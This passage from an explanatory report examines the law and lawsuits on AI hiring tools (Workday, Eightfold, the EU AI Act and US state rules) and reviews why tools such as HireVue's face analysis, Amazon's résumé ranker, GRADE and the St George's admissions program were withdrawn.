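The age claim has become more important since the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued its opinion. The office expressly excluded age discrimination from the opinion because age classifications receive less constitutional scrutiny than racial ones.

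On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the age collective, and opposed the plaintiffs' request to represent much larger classes in claims about race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings, which concern three features that match résumés to jobs or bring past applicants to recruiters' attention, so the case isn't about faces or interviews.

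Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000 people. It also says the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections. If that's right, it is a serious weakness in a case about age. The dispute also shows how hard the first step can be without records of each person's group.

Another of Workday's arguments is much weaker. The company says the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had switched on one of these features and at nearly 500 that hadn't. But people who got the job had no reason to join the lawsuit. If a feature cut older applicants' chance of an interview from 10% to 7%, they would lose nearly a third of their interviews, yet those turned down would still describe rejection or silence. Comparing selection rates at the two sets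 of employers would be far more informative.

The court is due to hear both requests on 9 March 2027. If Workday wins on the age claim, the 15,000 would have to sue separately, which few people would do over one lost job application. If it loses, the plaintiffs would still have to prove their case.

Vendor liability would matter to employers too, because they often can't inspect the models they buy, while a vendor can test its model across all its customers. But the vendor doesn't choose the cut-off or decide whether a recruiter reads the rejected applications, so making it solely responsible wouldn't make sense either. Treating the vendor as the employer's agent leaves both liable.

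### Kistler v. Eightfold

Two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, have tried a different approach that doesn't require proving discrimination. In January 2026 they sued Eightfold AI, which ranks applicants for large employers, in a California court. They allege that, without applicants' knowledge, the company gathers information from outside their applications and scores them from 0 to 5 on their likely fit for a job. They argue that this makes the score a consumer report, like a credit check.

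The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 defines consumer reports broadly enough to include information about someone's character or "personal characteristics" that a company assembles or evaluates for an employer to use in hiring. The employer must tell the applicant about the report and get written permission. Before rejecting an applicant because of the report, the employer must give them a copy. The company that produced the report must investigate any errors the applicant disputes.

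Eightfold denies the allegations and says it uses data that candidates share or its customers provide. The source of the data may matter a great deal, because a company that compiles its own dossiers looks a lot like a credit bureau, while one that only processes an employer's files can say that it supplies a tool. In 2024 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said the act can cover algorithmic scores of workers, but it withdrew that guidance in 2025.

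If the argument succeeds, Ruth could see her 5.8 and correct a garbled job title before the employer rejected her. That would help with errors like those Privacy International found, which affect people from every group. It would help less with a score for conscientiousness, because it isn't clear how anyone could show that the score should have been higher.

### Emotion and personality under the EU's AI Act

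Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited the use of AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the ban also covers recruitment. Companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The ban covers inferences from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a way of moving. Software that labels Ruth nervous based on video of her interview would be illegal, but software that flags nervous phrases in her transcript would probably be legal, because written words aren't biometric data. The ban also allows a system to detect that she smiled, as long as it doesn't infer that she was happy.

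A tool that rates a person's conscientiousness or intelligence from their face may also fall outside the act's ban on inferring emotions. The act's examples of emotions include anger, shame and amusement, which are passing states, while personality and ability are supposed to last. A separate ban on sorting people by their biometric data covers inferences about race, religion, sexual orientation and a few other characteristics, but not personality. If the tool first estimated how cheerful the person looked and used that to rate their personality, a regulator could reasonably say that it had inferred an emotion. That argument would be harder to make against a neural network that computes a personality score directly from pixels.

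This result is odd, because the case for scoring personality from a face is no stronger than the case for scoring emotions. Both practices have a weak scientific basis and can penalise people whose faces work differently.

Tools outside the ban still count as high-risk if employers use them to filter applications or evaluate candidates. Providers will have to manage risks, check their training data for bias, keep documentation and make human oversight possible. These duties were to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027.

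The act also requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which leaves open what the tool should be accurate about. If regulators accept agreement with strangers' first impressions as accuracy, a tool could meet this requirement even if nobody has checked whether it picks people who can do the job.

### Illinois, California and Colorado

Several American states have rules of their own, with different starting dates.

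| State | Starting date | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, video interviews | January 2020 | Notice, an explanation and consent before AI analyses an interview |
| Illinois, human rights law | January 2026 | Notice of AI use; no AI that has a discriminatory effect |
| California, civil rights rules | October 2025 | Discrimination law applies to automated tools; records kept for four years |
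| California, privacy rules | January 2027 | Notice, access to information and, in some cases, a right to opt out |
| Colorado | January 2027 | Notice, an explanation of adverse decisions and human review |

The Illinois video interview law applies most directly to tools that score interviews. An employer must explain in general terms how the AI works and which characteristics it uses, and delete the recording within 30 days if the applicant asks. An employer that relies only on AI to decide who gets an in-person interview must also report applicants' race and ethnicity to the state. That condition probably excludes most employers, since they tend to say that people make the decisions. The law sets no penalty for violations. A separate Illinois law on biometric data has stronger enforcement, because it lets people sue a company that scans the geometry of their face without written consent.

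Illinois's newer law bars employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating, regardless of intent, and from using ZIP codes as a proxy for a protected group. It gives applicants much the same protection that the federal government has stopped providing.

California's civil rights rules state that tools that analyse facial expressions or tone of voice could discriminate by race, sex or disability, and that an employer may have to offer some applicants an alternative. Whether a company tested for bias, and what it did about the results, can count as evidence in a lawsuit.

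The state's privacy rules come closer than most to requiring that a tool be valid. Employers needn't let applicants opt out of a tool used only to assess their ability to do the job, as long as it works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. An employer that relied on this exception for a face score would have to be ready to show that the score works.

In 2024, Colorado passed a broad law that would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but legislators delayed it and then replaced it with a narrower one in May 2026. The new law makes it easier for people to complain by letting them know that software rejected them and why, but it puts less pressure on companies to look for bias before anyone complains.

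Since October 2026, employers in Connecticut haven't been able to defend themselves against a discrimination claim by pointing out that an AI system was involved, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). The same law's notice requirements start a year later.

### Few laws protect the unattractive

In most of the United States, an employer may legally reject Ruth because it wants better-looking staff. If it used a tool that openly screened for looks, and the tool passed men and women and every racial group at equal rates, she would have no obvious claim under Title VII.

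Laws against discrimination by sex, age, race or disability can still apply to judgements of looks, though they don't protect people merely for being plain. An employer can't demand beauty only from women. In *Yanowitz v. L'Oréal* (2005), a manager had refused an order to dismiss a saleswoman whom an executive considered not attractive enough. California's highest court allowed the manager's retaliation claim to proceed because she could reasonably have believed the order was sex discrimination. A score that favours young faces may disadvantage older applicants. More than 20 American states now forbid discrimination against hair textures and styles associated with race. British law treats a severe disfigurement as a disability, and American disability law can cover disfigurement too.

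A few places go further and ban discrimination based on appearance itself. Washington, D.C., has protected "personal appearance" since 1977, including bodily characteristics, dress and grooming. Employers there can still set standards of dress or grooming for a reasonable business purpose. Michigan's law covers height and weight, as New York City's has since 2023. The Australian state of Victoria's law covers physical features.

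France added physical appearance to its list of forbidden grounds for discrimination in 2001. If a job applicant presents facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove that it had an objective reason for its decision. An applicant whom software rejected because of her face would have trouble finding such facts unless the employer told her that it had scored her face.

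## Tools that were withdrawn, and why

Most of the best-known withdrawals happened before the laws in the last section took effect. Two of the six tools described here, HireVue's interview scoring and Microsoft's face service, used people's appearance. The other four used proxies for merit, such as the wording of a résumé or a school's past exam results. Only one of the six was clearly withdrawn because an audit exposed its bias.

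### HireVue's face analysis

HireVue's software scored recorded interviews from the applicant's words, voice and facial movements, such as smiling or furrowing the brow. *In re HireVue*, a case summary by the US campaign group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), lists what the company said it could measure, including "cognitive ability", "psychological traits" and "emotional intelligence". HireVue said facial expressions made up 10% to 30% of a candidate's score. According to press coverage quoted in Language Log's *Lombroso and Lavater, reborn as fake AI*, some universities were training students how to look and speak for the software.

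In November 2019 EPIC filed its *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), accusing HireVue of deceiving candidates by saying it didn't use facial recognition. HireVue didn't identify people by their faces, but the FTC's definition of facial recognition also covers software that analyses a face to predict expressions or emotions. The complaint also called the scoring unfair, because candidates couldn't see or challenge their scores and HireVue hadn't shown that the scores were accurate, reliable or free of bias.

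EPIC's complaint doesn't show that the software discriminated, because none of these charges rested on a measured gap between groups. EPIC could hardly have measured one, since HireVue kept its algorithms and scores secret. EPIC also probably overstated how many employers used the scores when it put the number at 700. HireVue had about 700 customers, but its chief executive, Kevin Parker, said in 2021 that only about 20% of them, or roughly 140, used automated scoring. The rest had people review the videos.

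According to SHRM, HireVue stopped using face analysis in March 2020, four months after the complaint, but didn't announce this until January 2021. In the announcement, *Industry leadership*, the company's chief data scientist, Zuloaga (2021), wrote that it had removed visual analysis from its "new assessment models". That wording leaves open how long customers kept using older models, and HireVue had thousands of them.

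HireVue's main explanation was that analysing faces added little once its software had become better at analysing language. Zuloaga told Kahn (2021), in *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*, that nonverbal data contributed about 0.25% of a model's predictive power in most cases, and only 4% even for jobs with a lot of customer contact. Estée Lauder's statement that facial analysis made up 0.25% of its assessment data may be a garbled version of the same figure.

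A feature can make up 10% to 30% of a score and still add almost nothing to its accuracy. Zuloaga told SHRM that what people say and what their faces do often "align closely". Suppose a score is 80% words and 20% face, and the two usually agree. Dropping the face will then hardly change most people's results. But suppose one man's answers are one standard deviation above average, while an illness that stiffens his face puts his facial score two below. His total is

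0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−2) = 0.4

He falls from about the top 16% of applicants to the top 34%. HireVue could therefore be right that facial analysis barely affected accuracy, even if it seriously harmed a few people.

HireVue's executives have given different accounts of how much the criticism mattered. Parker told Wired's *Job Screening Service Halts Facial Analysis of Applicants* (2021) that face analysis was adding some value but "wasn't worth the concern". According to Marks's *How HireVue uses AI to help employers evaluate the skills*, Mike Hudy, the company's chief science officer, later insisted that HireVue had removed its controversial features only because they didn't improve accuracy. Parker's account is more believable, since it admits something unflattering. Still, HireVue waited ten months to tell its critics, which it probably would not have done if it had only wanted to quiet them.

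HireVue went on analysing speech, and EPIC (2021) objected that this carried similar risks. Zuloaga told SHRM that pauses and tone of voice were small factors and that the company was checking them for bias. Parker said HireVue didn't analyse accents. Fortune (2021) reported in June that the software turned speech into text and looked for signs of qualities such as adaptability and dependability. Zuloaga had acknowledged to Wired that it was harder to know whether a stutter could affect the system. So the withdrawal protected people with unusual facial movements, but not necessarily those with unusual speech.

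### Microsoft's emotion and gender labels

Developers sent Microsoft's Face service a photograph and got back estimates of the person's emotion, age and gender, along with details such as smile, hair and make-up. The service wasn't a hiring tool, but a vendor could have built those estimates into one that rated applicants.

Activists and academics had been saying for years that face analysis software could be biased, unreliable or invasive (Hill, 2022, *Microsoft Plans to Eliminate Face Analysis Tools in Push for 'Responsible A.I.'*). The best-known evidence was *Gender Shades*, a 2018 audit which found that commercial systems, including Microsoft's, misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men.

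Microsoft gave broader reasons for retiring the labels in *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*, none of which a more accurate gender label would have addressed. It said that experts don't agree on what "emotions" are, that the link between expressions and feelings doesn't hold across regions and groups, and that customers could use the labels to stereotype people or unfairly deny them services.

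New customers lost access to the labels in June 2022, and existing customers had until the end of June 2023. Microsoft kept using the same capabilities in products such as Seeing AI, an app for blind people. It also continued to offer face detection, which reports head position and whether someone wears glasses. Approved customers could use facial recognition to identify people.

### Amazon's résumé ranker

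Amazon's tool rated job applicants from one to five stars based on their résumés. According to five people familiar with the project, cited in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a team in Edinburgh built 500 models for different jobs and locations, starting in 2014, and trained each one to recognise about 50,000 terms. The models were trained on ten years of résumés, most of them from men.

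By 2015 Amazon knew that its hiring tool's ratings for technical jobs weren't neutral between men and women. The models penalised the word "women's", marked down graduates of two women's colleges and favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon corrected for particular terms but couldn't be sure the models wouldn't use other proxies for sex.

The tool also often recommended unqualified people, and Dastin's sources said Amazon shut the project down because the results were almost random. The company disbanded the team by early 2017, well over a year before the press reported on the project. No outside critic seems to have known about the tool while it existed.

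Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but didn't dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. The company kept a much simpler version for chores such as deleting duplicate profiles. One source said that by 2018 a new team in Edinburgh was trying automated screening again, this time with a focus on diversity.

### GRADE and the PhD applicants

The University of Texas at Austin's computer science department used a program called GRADE to sort PhD applications. Its inputs were grades, test scores, research interests, preferred supervisor, previous universities and the words in recommendation letters. Its designers, Waters and Miikkulainen, trained it to predict whether the admissions committee would admit an applicant, and expressed the prediction as a score from 0 to 5 (*GRADE*, 2013).

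The model used the department's professors' ratings of each university as "elite", "good" or "other", along with how often the committee had admitted applicants from there. A college whose graduates the committee usually turned down would therefore tend to count against the next applicant from there. The designers had no reliable way to extract publications and awards, so they left them out of GRADE and told reviewers to look for them.

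The program cut the time spent reading files by at least 74%. Someone still looked at every application, but those with weak scores often got only a quick check. Inside Higher Ed reports that some applicants had just one reviewer.

There was no direct evidence that GRADE discriminated, but nobody seems to have compared its scores across groups either. Miikkulainen's defence was that when the designers offered the model gender and ethnic origin as inputs, it gave them zero weight. He took this to mean that the committee hadn't used them. That doesn't follow, because of how the model chose its weights. It minimised

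Prediction error + λ × Σ|w|

The penalty works as in ridge regression, except that it adds up the sizes of the weights instead of their squares. This reduces many weights to exactly zero, and GRADE used only 58 of its 427 features. A zero weight for gender means that gender improved the predictions too little once the model had the other features. If the committee had preferred applicants whose letters said "trailblazing" to those whose letters said "caring", and referees used these words differently for men and women, the model could have reproduced the whole preference from those words, without any weight on gender.

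On 30 November 2020, Yasmeen Musthafa, a physics student in California, criticised GRADE on Twitter. The next day, while its creators were giving an online talk about it, the department tweeted that it had stopped using the program because such systems could encode bias. A university spokesperson told The Register (*Uni revealed it killed off its PhD-applicant screening AI*, 2020) that the department had stopped in early 2020 because the program had become hard to maintain. Horizons' *No more AI for application assessments* says the decision followed Musthafa's criticism, but by the university's account only the announcement came after it. Human reviewers took over all of the screening, and Miikkulainen said there were no plans for a replacement.

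### England's exam grades

In 2020 the British government cancelled England's summer exams because of the pandemic, and the exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to award grades. Teachers predicted each student's grade and ranked the students in each subject. For larger classes, the algorithm used the ranking but not the predicted grades. It calculated how many of each grade a school should get, mainly from the school's results in the previous three years and its students' earlier exam results, then assigned them in rank order. If it allowed a class two As, the student ranked third got a B at best, however good her work was.

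The algorithm lowered almost 40% of teachers' predictions for A-levels, the exams that decide university places. It relied on teachers' predictions for very small classes, which were more common in private schools. Those predictions tended to be generous, so the method favoured private-school students even though it used no information about family wealth.

Students protested in the streets, and four days after the A-level results came out the government agreed to give each student their teacher's predicted grade, or the algorithm's if it was higher. Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024) found in *The Fall of an Algorithm* that such mass corrections are rare, and that most organisations that abandon an algorithm leave its past decisions in place.

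Teachers' predictions weren't neutral either. Under them, the share of A-levels awarded one of the top two grades rose from about a quarter in 2019 to more than a third, the kind of inflation the algorithm was meant to prevent.

### St George's medical school

The oldest case, and the one with the clearest evidence of discrimination, is a computer program that St George's Hospital Medical School in London used to decide which applicants to interview. Geoffrey Franglen, a member of staff, wrote it to imitate the school's selectors. By 1979 its scores had a 90% to 95% correlation with theirs, according to *A Blot on the Profession* (1988), an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*. By 1982 the school used it for all initial selection. Application forms didn't ask about race, so the school inferred it from surnames and places of birth and included it in the score.

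William Evans, a junior administrator, raised concerns in 1984, but his manager told him to keep them confidential. Two years later Joe Collier, a senior lecturer, happened to pass Evans's open door while Evans was using the program. In *A racist episode* (2020), Collier describes asking Evans to enter the same applicant first as a white man and then as a woman who wasn't white. The score went from 19, which meant an interview, to 37, which meant rejection. Since Collier changed both characteristics at once, his test couldn't separate their effects, but Evans told him that race counted for much more than sex.

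Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke reported the school to the Commission for Racial Equality, which found it guilty of discrimination. The school may have denied interviews to as many as 60 of its roughly 2,000 applicants a year because of their race or sex. It interviewed about a quarter of applicants, so that is up to about one applicant denied for every eight interviewed. The school abandoned the program and offered places to three people it had rejected.

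The human selectors whose choices the program had copied remained, though the commission recommended training them. St George's also had a better record than most London medical schools. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. Other schools may have discriminated more, but without such a program, nobody could test them by entering the same applicant twice and comparing the results.

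### What ended each tool

| Tool | Main inputs | Used appearance? | Who pressed | Most likely reason it ended | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HireVue's face analysis | Facial movements, alongside voice and words | Yes | EPIC and the press | Little added accuracy, and public criticism | Scoring of speech |
| Microsoft's labels | Photographs | Yes | Academics and activists | Weak science and risk of misuse | Face detection, restricted recognition, Seeing AI |
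| Amazon's ranker | Résumés | No | Nobody known outside the company | Near-random results, with sex bias | A simpler tool and a new team |
| GRADE | Grades, universities, letters | No | Critics, after its use had ended | Maintenance, perhaps also fear of bias | Human review |
| England's exam algorithm | Schools' past results, teachers' rankings | No | Students and the press | Mass protest | Its higher grades |
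| St George's program | Application forms | No | Two lecturers, then the commission | Proof of illegal discrimination | Human selection |

St George's is the best example of a tool being withdrawn because of an audit. A senior committee had reviewed the program and seen nothing wrong with it, but Collier later found the problem with a simple perturbation audit, and an official inquiry confirmed it.

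The other cases don't fit the pattern as well. HireVue dropped face analysis months before it published the ORCAA audit, which didn't cover that feature. GRADE was apparently never audited for group differences. Amazon's own staff found the sex bias, but the company tried to repair the models and kept the project going for more than a year. Microsoft, too, first responded to *Gender Shades* with a repair, announcing in 2018 that it had greatly reduced its errors on darker-skinned faces. *Gender Shades* may have contributed to the withdrawal four years later by drawing attention to the whole field.

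Johnson and colleagues are more positive about audits, calling large ones "a highly effective tool". They studied 40 contested algorithms from many fields, 24 of which had been abandoned by at least one user. But they selected cases with plenty of public documentation, so their sample probably overrepresents tools that auditors and journalists had investigated. A company that quietly drops a product because it costs too much leaves little for researchers to find. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that owners may have had financial reasons they didn't make public.

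News coverage can get a tool withdrawn quickly. Oregon's child-welfare agency decided to drop a risk-scoring tool about two weeks after a critical Associated Press story. But reporters can't press a company over a tool they haven't heard of, and Amazon had already dropped its tool by the time Reuters revealed it.

Low predictive value is a convincing explanation for Amazon's withdrawal and at least part of the explanation for HireVue's. Companies also have a reason to prefer this explanation, since saying that a feature didn't work is embarrassing, but saying that it was biased could help a rejected applicant sue. The University of Texas mentioned bias while critics were paying attention and maintenance when a reporter asked later, so neither statement is strong evidence of its motive.

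Legal risk was decisive at St George's and may have influenced HireVue, which faced EPIC's complaint and, from January 2020, the Illinois law on video interviews. But Johnson and colleagues found that abandoning an algorithm through court or regulatory enforcement took much longer, often years. In an Idaho case over cuts to home care, the lawyers spent 2,000 hours reaching a settlement.

The exam algorithm was withdrawn fastest, probably because everyone it affected got their result at about the same time, knew that an algorithm had produced it, and could compare it with their teacher's prediction. Job applicants rarely have these advantages. Ruth would get her rejection alone, might not know that software had scored her, and would have no other score to compare with the software's.

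### Functions that came back

Abandoned tools often survive elsewhere, a pattern Johnson and colleagues call "reincarnation". After Los Angeles police stopped using the crime-prediction software PredPol, its maker renamed itself Geolitica and kept selling to other cities. Another company later bought some of its technology.

All six withdrawals described here date from 2022 or earlier, and general-purpose AI models have since made several of the withdrawn functions easy to get. Microsoft no longer sells emotion labeling, but the vision-language models in Gulati and colleagues' experiment judged people from photographs when told to choose. Outside the EU, which bans inferring emotions at work, an employer may need only a chatbot and a photograph to get such judgments.

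Amazon's idea has also come back. One of Dastin's sources said the company wanted an engine that would take 100 résumés and "spit out the top five", which a recruiter can now ask a chatbot to do in a few minutes. Amazon could shut down its project by disbanding one team, but an employer today may not know which of its recruiters are using chatbots this way.
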